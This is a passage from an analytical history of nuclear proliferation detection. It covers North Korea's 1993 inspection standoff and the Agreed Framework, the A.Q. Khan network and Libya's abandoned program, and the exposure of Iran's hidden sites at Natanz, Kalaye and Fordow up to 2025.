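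The agency already knew from the samples that something was missing, and the pictures showed it where to look. If the undeclared separation took place around 1990, the agency detected it only a few years later, and most of that time passed before North Korea let any inspectors in.

### The special inspection that never happened

Blix first asked for an informal visit to the two sites, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. After two months of meetings and cables led nowhere, he formally demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first time the IAEA had done so for an undeclared site. Time's *Bomb Brigades* portrayed the agency as anxious to avoid another embarrassment like Iraq.

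North Korea replied that both sites were military and had no nuclear role. It also objected to the agency's use of third-party information. Blix answered that military equipment did not exempt a site from inspection, and offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets. On 25 February, after seeing the pictures in a closed session, the Board of Governors backed his demand without a vote.

North Korea then said it could not consider receiving inspectors in a "state of semi-war", citing a joint US and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council.

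The referral achieved very little. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed a penalty, abstained even on the call to comply. North Korea opened talks with the United States and suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, the day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. It then claimed a special status, partly inside the treaty and partly outside.

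In a paper circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea argued that inspectors were entitled to check only that it had diverted nothing since February 1993. These inspections could not have resolved the discrepancy, which concerned plutonium separated before then.

### Why the United States did not attack

The dispute became a crisis in the spring of 1994, when North Korea began unloading the reactor's used fuel. It refused to let inspectors set aside and measure the rods that could have shown how the reactor had run in earlier years. North Korea could also have separated enough plutonium from the fuel for several bombs.

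President Bill Clinton's administration considered bombing Yongbyon, and Defense Secretary William Perry had the Pentagon prepare a plan. Officials were confident that a strike could destroy the main facilities but much less confident about what would follow. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and US planners expected that a full-scale war would kill or wound tens of thousands of Americans and hundreds of thousands of South Koreans. A strike on Yongbyon also would not have destroyed any plutonium already hidden elsewhere.

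Washington instead sought UN sanctions and prepared to send more troops to South Korea, while North Korea warned that it would treat sanctions as an act of war. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the program while the two governments negotiated.

North Korea, unlike Iraq in 1991, was not a defeated country, and it could make a war extremely costly for everyone involved.

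### What the Agreed Framework froze

American and North Korean negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to shut down the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and a plant that made reactor fuel. It also agreed to stop building two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze, and the used fuel would stay in storage until both sides could dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea.

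In return, under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994), the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive up to 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments would move toward normal relations, and the United States would give formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

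The agreement postponed the question that had started the crisis. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. Until then it could keep the two waste sites closed to inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2002) describes the US objective as giving "primacy to the freeze". American negotiators accepted uncertainty about a small amount of existing plutonium so that they could stop North Korea from producing much more.

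The Framework also never mentions uranium enrichment. North Korea promised to stay in the NPT and to take steps to implement a joint declaration with South Korea, in which both countries had renounced enrichment plants. But the Framework gave inspectors no new way to look for such plants.

The freeze held for just over eight years. The reactor project fell far behind, partly because a North Korean missile test in 1998 strained relations with Washington. By the end of the freeze, the first reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008, according to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Full inspections depended on progress with the reactors, so each construction delay meant the IAEA had to wait longer to return to its questions from 1992.

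### The collapse and the first test

In October 2002 the US government announced that North Korea had admitted to an American official that it had a secret enrichment program. The IAEA asked North Korea whether this was true and got no direct answer. In November the United States and its partners suspended the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze, saying it needed the reactors for electricity.

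The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that the North Koreans cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December. The next day they disabled the cameras at the storage pond, which held more than 8,000 used fuel rods, and by 24 December they had done the same at the reprocessing plant. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December. Monitoring had worked as intended, since the agency learned of each step at once, but the inspectors could not stop any of them.

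On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted the notice it had given in 1993, which it had suspended with one day left.

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, less than four years after the inspectors left. Its early test devices used plutonium, the material the Framework was designed to control.

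### The enrichment plants

Meanwhile, North Korea had been working on enrichment with supplies from Pakistan. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a later agreement, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Outsiders first saw an enrichment plant only because the government chose to show them one.

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and two Stanford colleagues to a new building at Yongbyon's fuel fabrication site. Hecker reported in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that it contained 2,000 recently completed centrifuges. His hosts told him they were producing low-enriched uranium for a reactor. The Deccan Herald quoted him as saying he had expected "a few small cascades", or linked groups of centrifuges. In an article the following month, Hecker (2010)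 wrote that he was not surprised that a program existed but was stunned by its size and sophistication.

The visit came eight years after the American accusation. It confirmed that North Korea could enrich uranium but did not show when it had learned to do so. Inspectors had been at Yongbyon until 2009, and North Korea is unlikely to have developed, built and installed 2,000 centrifuges in less than two years. It had probably done much of the work at a site that inspectors had never visited.

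In the Nautilus Institute's version of his report, Hecker wrote that a military attack was "out of the question" and that tighter sanctions would not reverse the program. By then North Korea had tested two bombs, so an attacker risked nuclear retaliation as well as artillery fire on Seoul.

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and follows the program through satellite images and published material. North Korea began constructing another building at Yongbyon in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, described a new facility there that resembled the existing enrichment plant, Euronews (2026) reported. Kim Jong Un visited an enrichment plant in June, and state media published photographs of the centrifuges inside. The IAEA compared those photographs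 with satellite images and identified the new building as a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades.

The agency described this in a report dated 28 August 2026. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), the agency also found signs that an annex to another enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January. On 18 November Grossi told the Board that North Korea had also extended the original Yongbyon plant and had finished the outside of the extension by late October.

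Others believe there are more sites. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists a suspected plant at Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were running every day, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

Estimates of output are less certain because nobody outside the country can measure what the centrifuges produce. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, that Kangson and the two Yongbyon plants can together produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. That is roughly 13 significant quantities. Grossi has cited an estimate that North Korea already has a few dozen warheads, but cautioned that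 increases in production are hard to calculate without visiting the sites.

### Did the freeze buy time or give cover?

Defenders of the Agreed Framework argue, with good evidence, that it delayed a plutonium bomb by years. Inspectors were continuously present from 1994 to 2002, while the small reactor stood idle and the fuel rods stayed in their pond. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed those rods, which it could have done almost a decade earlier without the freeze. The two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished, may matter even more. Together they would have had fifty times the electrical capacity of the small one, and reactors of this type make plutonium roughly in proportion to their power.

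Critics reply that North Korea collected oil and diplomatic benefits for freezing one route to a bomb while it worked on another. The Framework did make this easier by leaving enrichment out of the text, putting off full inspections, and giving Washington a reason not to press too hard. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* describes the same problem more generally. The IAEA and leading governments were reluctant to abandon a process that might still succeed, which gave the state under inspection more leverage.

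But the Framework did not keep inspectors out of any site they could otherwise have entered, because North Korea had already refused a special inspection in 1993. The large plant Hecker saw appeared long after the freeze ended, so it is weak evidence of how far enrichment had advanced by 2002.

The two readings differ most on what the United States should have done when it learned of the enrichment program. Continuing to send oil would have rewarded cheating, but stopping the shipments gave North Korea an occasion to restart its plutonium program, which was much closer to producing a bomb. The United States had no acceptable way to prevent that restart.

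## How were the A.Q. Khan network and Libya's bomb program found?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment program, sold centrifuge technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya through a network that no inspectors were monitoring. The network operated for about fifteen years before British and American intelligence officers understood what it was, and they watched it for three more years before they acted against it. The IAEA learned of Libya's purchases in December 2003, when Libya announced them.

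### How the technology left the Netherlands

Khan studied in Delft and Leuven, and from 1972 he worked at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that helped develop centrifuges for the Dutch enrichment program. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, which made Pakistan's own nuclear effort more urgent. Khan left his job at the end of 1975 and used Dutch and German designs to build an enrichment plant in Pakistan. Pakistan tested its first bomb in 1998. Pakistanis revered him as the "father of the bomb", according to the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006).

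Frits Veerman, who worked with Khan at FDO, warned the Dutch security service early on that Khan was spying for Pakistan. The service already knew about Khan's activities, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the Dutch Socialist Party (SP). But the police arrested Veerman instead of Khan and interrogated him for three days.

In July 1979 a secret Dutch government report concluded that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge design. The public version for parliament left out this finding, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a Dutch history of the enrichment company. Prosecutors announced a criminal investigation in 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because they had no way to extradite him.

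Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another reason for the inaction. He told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 and again in 1986 not to detain Khan, because it wanted to learn more about his activities (Expatica, *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go*, 2005). He described the American plan as letting Khan go and following him (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). This is one politician's memory of events up to thirty years earlier. If he is right, the United States first chose to watch Khan before Pakistan had an enrichment plant, and that choice helped Pakistan get the bomb.

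By the 1980s the United States also had political reasons to hold back. US law required the government to cut off aid to any country whose agents illegally tried to buy goods for a nuclear weapons program. In 1987 American prosecutors caught a man named Pervez doing this for Pakistan, and a court convicted him. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, President Ronald Reagan continued the aid anyway because he needed Pakistan's help in the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

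### From buying to selling

Khan had equipped Pakistan's program through European engineers and traders, some of whom he had known since his years in the Netherlands. The same people could supply other countries. In about 1984 or 1985, one of them, a German engineer, reportedly joined talks on selling centrifuge designs to Iran.

Much of what outsiders know about the brokers comes from BSA Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir's account appears in the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). He said that in 1994 or 1995 he shipped two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges to Iran, and that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

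The North Korean sales are harder to trace. By 1999, US analysts suspected that Khan was helping North Korea enrich uranium. Hansen thinks the evidence behind the US accusation in October 2002 most likely came from inside the network.

Tahir called the Khan network a loose one with no rigid hierarchy. He had an obvious reason to play down his own importance, but the Libyan order fits his description. The centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries hired companies to make the equipment. The IAEA traced Libya's supplies to companies and other entities in thirteen countries, including Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and Japan.

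One of the workshops was a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. It belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, which made parts for cars and the oil industry. Tahir brought it an order worth about 13 million Malaysian ringgit and supplied a Swiss consultant to oversee the work. The staff thought the parts were for oil and gas customers in Dubai. The consultant took back each drawing when a part was finished, saying this was to protect trade secrets. Between December 2002 and August 2003 the factory sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai, and Tahir arranged their transport from there to Libya.

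IAEA safeguards track nuclear material, so they could hardly have exposed the network's trade, which was mostly in machines, parts and drawings. Pakistan was outside the NPT. Malaysia was a member, but a machine shop with no uranium had no material for inspectors to check. Kelley notes that even Libya's possession of bomb drawings did not breach its safeguards agreement.

Export controls were the more relevant defense, but many of the goods had ordinary uses. The aluminum for the Malaysian parts was not controlled. Police later showed photographs of the finished parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. To recognize the parts, the experts would have needed to know about the network first. Inspectors in Libya also found a Japanese precision measuring machine that Scomi had bought in 2001, according to Japanese press reports cited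 in Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*.

### Libya's slow start

Libya's safeguards agreement took effect in 1980, when its declared program consisted of a small Soviet research reactor and a related test assembly at Tajura, near Tripoli. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs the nuclear work Libya did not declare. Between 1984 and 1990, Libyan scientists irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the declared reactor and separated a small amount of plutonium. Libya also bought a small uranium conversion plant that it never operated. A foreign expert tried for about a decade to help Libya build centrifuges and left in 1992 without producing one that worked.

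In January 1984, Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. A senior Libyan official decided that the country lacked the skilled people and industry to use it. New talks between 1989 and 1991 led to a deal, but Libya felt what Khan provided was not worth the price. In 1992, the UN imposed an embargo on Libya over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and received some.

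Libya went back to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 centrifuges of an older type and parts for another 200. It did not successfully test a machine until October 2000, and it had not completed a cascade when it moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002.

By then Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Parts for them began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but the rotating parts were missing, so Libya could not have assembled a complete machine from that shipment. US officials put Libya's total payments to the network at $100 million, according to OODA Loop (2004), a security news service.

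### Should the agencies have moved sooner?

During the 1990s British intelligence picked up occasional signs that Khan was discussing nuclear sales. By early 2000 it knew he was at the center of an international network, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. The CIA reached a similar view and ran agents inside the network. In 2000 it reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman to track Khan's sales, Hansen writes. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later said that British and American intelligence had identified the network's scientists, front companies, finances and factories on three continents.

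The detection lag was therefore about five years from Libya's return to the network in 1995, and more than fifteen from its first undeclared work. But finding the purchases did not stop them. The IAEA's dates for deliveries to Libya can be set beside British intelligence assessments that later became public:

| When | What Libya received | What British intelligence had concluded by then |
|---|---|---|
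| September 2000 | Two advanced centrifuges and two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | Khan was linked to enrichment sales to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya |
| February 2001 | A large cylinder, bringing the total to about two tonnes | The network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts |
| Late 2001 to early 2002 | A precision machine workshop, and documents on how to design and build a bomb | By March 2002, Khan was running the business through Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia |
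| From December 2002 | Parts for thousands of advanced centrifuges | The network was central to all of Libya's nuclear weapons work |

Tenet defended the wait in his memoir, quoted in Tobey's *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017). He argued that acting on the first piece of evidence would have removed only the top of the network and let it "regenerate and grow again". The argument is strong. The early information was fragmentary, and a loose group of brokers could probably have replaced anyone the police arrested. A raid would also have warned Khan's customers, some of whom the agencies had not yet identified. Meanwhile, the CIA could do some damage from inside. Hansen reports that it secretly sabotaged some of the equipment on its way to buyers.

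The case for moving sooner is that a government can seize centrifuges years later but can't be sure of recovering every copy of a bomb design. Collins and Frantz, who are among the CIA's harshest critics, accuse the agency in *Fallout* of disregarding the network for more than 25 years while Khan sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Each side has a point about a different period. From 2000 to 2003, the agencies were collecting evidence for an operation they did carry out, and their main target was a country that could not make much use of what it bought. The earlier delay is much harder to defend. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western governments knew enough about Khan to obstruct him, and he used those years to equip Pakistan and start selling to Iran. According to Hansen, US intelligence did not learn the extent of his cooperation with Iran until 2000. If the CIA did not know about that trade,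 it cannot have been deliberately letting it continue, and following Khan seems to have taught it less than it hoped.

### The seizure of the BBC China

On 20 March 2003, as the Iraq War began, a British intelligence official flew to Washington with a message from Tripoli. Saif al-Islam Qadhafi, a son of Libya's leader, and Musa Kusa, its intelligence chief, wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. Officers from the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, met the Libyans several times over the next six months. The Libyans hinted that they would give up their programs, but they would not agree to verification. In September, Muammar Qadhafi said he wanted to "clean the file", then became agitated when his visitors suggested inspections.

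Around the same time, the agencies learned that Tahir had sent centrifuge parts to Libya on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Seizing the parts would show Khan that he had been exposed, so the Americans first went to Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. Tenet met him in a New York hotel on 25 September and showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. He told Musharraf that Khan was betraying Pakistan by selling its secrets. Tobey points out that Pakistanis were far more likely to turn against Khan for treason than for spreading nuclear weapons.

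In early October, with the consent of Germany and Italy, the ship went to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, labeled "used machine parts" on the cargo list. Tahir told the Malaysian police that other goods for Libya on the same ship went through untouched, and that a shipment of electrical equipment reached Libya two weeks later.

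A British officer confronted the Libyans with the seizure on 7 October. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment. But on 19 October they let American and British experts into the country for the first time. The experts stayed for ten days and left convinced that Libya was still hiding part of its nuclear work. The agencies then showed the Libyans more of what they knew. During a second visit, in December, Libya admitted that it had a nuclear weapons program and bomb designs from Khan. On 19 December 2003 its foreign minister publicly renounced the program.

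The Bush administration credited the seizure to its new Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement among governments to stop weapons-related cargo. Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks the agencies would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that it was easier because Germany and Italy had already joined the initiative.

Khan confessed and apologized on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan put him under house arrest, which also kept American and IAEA investigators from questioning him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland.

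### What inspectors found

Libya briefed the IAEA's director general on 20 December, the day after its public announcement. The agency had applied safeguards there for 23 years without discovering the enrichment program, the plutonium experiments or the dealings with Khan.

American and British teams flew the most sensitive items out of Libya in January 2004, including the uranium hexafluoride and crucial centrifuge parts. A ship took most of the rest in March. In a resolution adopted that month and circulated by the United Nations (2004), the IAEA's Board noted Libya's past breaches with concern but welcomed its decision to accept the Additional Protocol.

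Kelley and one other IAEA inspector investigated whether Libya had worked on the bomb itself. They visited about 20 facilities and spent an estimated 30 person-days in the field, compared with about 3,000 in Iraq. They had one day to study the bomb documents before the United States and Britain took the papers away. Libyan officials agreed to almost every visit but refused to hand over government orders and financial records. Kelley attributes the refusal to fear of exposing corruption.

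The IAEA found that Libya had never enriched uranium and saw no sign that it had begun work on a weapon. Libya also lacked the capability to make weapon components. Yet US intelligence had estimated in 1999 that Libya could have a bomb by 2015, and in 2001 it moved the date up to 2007. The WMD Commission considered Libya a success for US intelligence because the agencies knew fairly accurately what equipment the country had bought, though they wrongly assumed that Libya could make it work.

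Accounts differ on whether the agencies knew about the bomb designs. Kelley writes that Western intelligence did not know the drawings existed until Libya revealed them. But according to the WMD Commission, US intelligence had learned that Khan's network was supplying Libya with a weapon design. The commission's account is probably more reliable, because it had access to secret files, while no government briefed Kelley before he went to Libya. The agencies may still have been surprised by how complete the documents were.

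Even with Libya's help, the IAEA could not confirm the program's full history. It called many of Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it lacks the evidence to call them "consistent". In the timeline it provided in December 2003, Libya left out its dealings with Khan before 1995. The IAEA learned of them in 2007 from members of the network.

Kelley recalls that Libya quickly stopped cooperating once the United States and Britain were satisfied and lifted sanctions. After Qadhafi lost power in 2011, the new authorities found chemical munitions that he had never declared.

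### Why did Libya give up the program?

The Bush administration gave much of the credit to the Iraq War. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said Qadhafi decided to "come clean" once Bush had made it clear how dangerous his position was (The Washington Times, 2004). The timing supports Feith, since Libya's message reached Washington as the invasion began. Kelley also believes Libya feared it would be invaded next.

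But Libya had wanted better relations with the West since the late 1990s. It needed foreign investment, especially in its decaying oil facilities, and it was already talking to British and American intelligence officers about Lockerbie and terrorism. Before evidence of the new purchases emerged in 1999 and 2000, some US analysts had suggested that giving up the weapons would be a natural next step. Sanctions had also hurt the program directly by delaying equipment ordered in 1991.

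Sanctions alone do not explain the decision, because Libya kept buying centrifuge parts until 2003. Qadhafi may have believed for several years that he could repair relations and keep the program too. The war probably sped up his decision, but six months after it began he was still resisting inspections. He accepted them only after the seizure of the BBC China, when his negotiators could see how much the other side knew. The best explanation is that Libya wanted a deal because it needed trade and investment, and agreed to include the whole nuclear program because the program had been exposed.

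The program's poor results made that deal easier for Qadhafi to accept. He had spent more than twenty years and a great deal of money, and he was nowhere near a bomb. A government a few months away from one would have given up much more by accepting the deal.

Security assurances seem to have mattered less, although Qadhafi cared about them. He asked Stephen Kappes, the CIA's lead negotiator, whether he could trust Bush, and Kappes told him he could if Libya disarmed. The United States offered a return to the "family of nations", which is much weaker than a treaty commitment to defend Libya or not attack it. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Qadhafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Other governments would have reason to want a firmer promise before making a similar deal.

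### Missing designs and possible customers

The IAEA was most worried about information the network had stored on computers. Some members had documents on making and testing weapon components, and these were more up to date than a related document inspectors had found in Iran. Anyone with access to the files could have copied them, and no one can reliably find out how many copies exist. Some evidence was also lost when Switzerland dropped its criminal case against the CIA's Swiss agents in 2007 and destroyed their electronic files, which annoyed officials who thought it could have kept them safely.

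Investigators also could not establish where Libya's uranium hexafluoride came from. The IAEA compared its impurities with those of known materials and found no match. Tahir said Khan had told him that uranium and complete centrifuges went by air from Pakistan to Libya. If so, it is hard to believe that nobody else in the Pakistani state noticed. Khan's confession covered sales between 1986 and 1993 and left out most of the Libyan deliveries.

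Iran, Libya and North Korea are the only confirmed buyers. The network also made an offer to Iraq in 1990, according to documents listed on *Chapter 6*, an Institute for Science and International Security web page that accompanies a book about Khan. In February 2004, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei said his staff were still trying to learn whether other countries had received the technology or the weapon design (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog report chief hails Libyan cooperation*, 2004). The agency was still investigating the network more than four years later.

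## What did Iran hide before June 2025, and who found it?

Iran accepted IAEA safeguards in 1974. In 1985 it began a secret enrichment program that became public only in 2002. Over the next two decades, exiles, spies and private analysts named most of the places where Iran had hidden nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then worked out what had happened there, as far as Iran let them. Iran has always said that its program is peaceful, and nobody has shown that it ever built a bomb.

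### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group said front companies were buying the equipment, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012). It also said Iran had disguised Natanz as a project to stop the desert from spreading, run through a company called Kala (Wisconsin Project, 2003).

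US intelligence probably found both sites before the exiles who became famous for discovering them. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, cites reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that US agencies had suspected the sites for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing records, and had given the IAEA the exact coordinates in mid-2002. An earlier post, Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), contends that someone then leaked the information to the exiles. Many people believe Israeli intelligence did so, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*. A secondhand tip would explain why the exiles had the right place but the wrong purpose. They described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel, and the Institute for Science and International Security publicly identified it as a probable centrifuge plant in December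 2002.

IAEA staff had visited Iran four times since 1991, at its invitation, to look for undeclared nuclear work. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) explains that they were unlikely to find any because they agreed on the sites and dates with Iran beforehand. To avoid an atmosphere of mistrust, they also declined to carry satellite navigation equipment, which would have let them confirm that their hosts had taken them to the right place. Iran then cited the visits as proof that it had nothing to hide.

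In September 2002 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, asked Iran about the two sites, but he did not see Natanz until February 2003. Iran was finishing a pilot plant there for about 1,000 centrifuges and building another for more than 50,000. The IAEA reported on its investigation in June, August and November that year, each time under the title *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

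Building these plants in secret was not clearly illegal. Iran's agreement required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and the plant at Arak made heavy water, which safeguards did not cover. Since 1992 the IAEA had been asking members to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, a rule known as modified Code 3.1. Iran was the last to accept the rule, and did so only after ElBaradei's visit.

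The IAEA uncovered the first clear breach by repeatedly asking another government whether it had sold uranium to Iran. Soon after that government confirmed the sale, Iran admitted that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them.

### The Kalaye Electric workshop

The company the exiles called Kala was probably Kalaye Electric, which had a workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 the IAEA asked Iran about published reports of enrichment work at the workshop. Iranian officials said it had made centrifuge parts but that nobody had tested a centrifuge with uranium there or anywhere else in Iran.

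Iran at first refused to let inspectors into the workshop. They saw part of it in March and all of it in May, but they could not take samples until August. By then workers had altered the building considerably. Iran said the changes were made to convert a storeroom into a laboratory.

The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, that did not match anything Iran had declared. Inspectors had also found highly enriched particles in samples taken at the Natanz pilot plant before Iran put any uranium into it.

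Other checks cast doubt on Iran's account. The agency's centrifuge experts judged that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz without testing machines with uranium gas. Inspectors noticed that a cylinder from the 1991 shipment weighed less than it should have. Iran said 1.9 kg of gas had leaked through valves.

On 21 October 2003, ten days before an IAEA Board deadline, Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye. It also disclosed a laser enrichment program and small-scale plutonium separation. It blamed the highly enriched particles on imported centrifuge parts, which was plausible because the Khan network had sold Iran used Pakistani machines. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization wrote that fear of wider sanctions had kept Iran from disclosing more. That fear is a better explanation for Iran's hiding its foreign purchases than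 for the story about the valves.

Some of the exiles' other tips that year were less accurate. Inspectors visited three locations at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in Tehran that the exiles had named, and saw nothing connected to enrichment. Iran first described Lashkar Ab'ad, another site on the exiles' list, as a laboratory for general laser research. Iran later admitted that the site had been a pilot plant for laser enrichment and that it had dismantled the equipment in May 2003, the same month the exiles named the site.

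In November the IAEA concluded that Iran had followed a "policy of concealment" until the previous month, but it had so far found no evidence that the hidden work was part of a weapons program. Inspectors had taken about 17 years to detect that work, and US intelligence perhaps 15 or 16. Iran suspended enrichment and agreed to act as if the Additional Protocol were in force. But the dispute continued. The IAEA's Board formally found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in early 2006. The IAEA (2014) counted 12 Board resolutions on Iran between 2003 and 2012.

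### The weapons work before 2004

The IAEA and Western governments now say Iran had an organized nuclear weapons program until 2003, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. Iran denies it. The program was code-named the Amad Plan, and inspectors never saw it in operation. According to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a monograph from a Washington think tank critical of how the IAEA handled Iran, the exposure of Natanz and the invasion of Iraq made Iran's leaders fear Iran would be next, so they reorganized the work and spread it among institutions where some of it could pass as civilian research.

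They also began clearing sites. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes one of them, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, as a former headquarters of the program. Iran razed it in late 2003 and early 2004 and said the city had needed the land for a road. Albright's institute published satellite images of the demolition, and the IAEA used them to ask for access. Inspectors arrived in June 2004 but found nothing left to sample, and Iran would not let them examine the rubble it had hauled away.

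Because so little physical evidence remained, the case for a weapons program rested mainly on documents that foreign intelligence services gave the IAEA. In November 2011 the IAEA published a detailed account based largely on that material. Iran called the documents forgeries. US agencies had judged in 2007, "with high confidence", that Iran stopped its weapons program in 2003. If they were right, the public learned about the program only after its main phase was over.

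### Fordow

The Fordow enrichment plant, built inside a mountain near Qom, is the clearest case of outsiders finding an Iranian plant before it could operate. Albright and colleagues trace it to the Amad Plan and say Iran kept building it in secret after 2003. Western intelligence services found it several years later and watched it.

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known about it for some time. Iran had probably learned that they knew before it told the IAEA. Inspectors visited the plant, at Fordow, in October and found construction well advanced but no centrifuges installed.

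Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen the Fordow site in 2007, as a backup in case someone bombed Natanz. Satellite pictures showed activity there as early as 2002. The date mattered legally because Iran had accepted the IAEA's early-reporting rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it would no longer follow it. The IAEA holds that a state cannot drop the rule on its own, but even if it could, Iran should have reported a plant it had begun before 2007.

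Exposure brought Fordow under safeguards but did not close it. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium there to 60 percent.

### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions.

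Inspectors could now follow most of the supply chain for enrichment. They monitored the uranium Iran mined and milled, the workshops that made the main moving parts of centrifuges, and the stored centrifuges that Iran had removed from its plants. Instruments at Natanz measured enrichment continuously. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally. If it objected to a visit to a suspect site, a commission of the deal's parties could settle the dispute within 24 days.

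This made a secret enrichment plant much harder to supply, because Iran would have needed uranium and centrifuges that no inspector had counted, as well as a hidden building. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in Iran* records that in November 2017 the agency said it had more inspection powers in Iran and knew more about its program. In March 2018 the agency reported that Iran was keeping its commitments.

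The full system operated for about five years, from January 2016 to February 2021. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures (IAEA, 2025). In 2022 it removed many of the IAEA's cameras.

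Inspectors could still visit the declared plants and measure the uranium there. In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). But inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made or where all of them were. They could not reconstruct this from the records they had, so even a return to full monitoring would have left a gap of several years in their knowledge.

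Iran argues that the monitoring it ended was voluntary and depended on the other parties keeping their side of the deal. That argument is reasonable for the cameras in the centrifuge workshops, but harder to defend for the early reporting of new plants, which Iran had accepted 12 years before the deal.

### The archive

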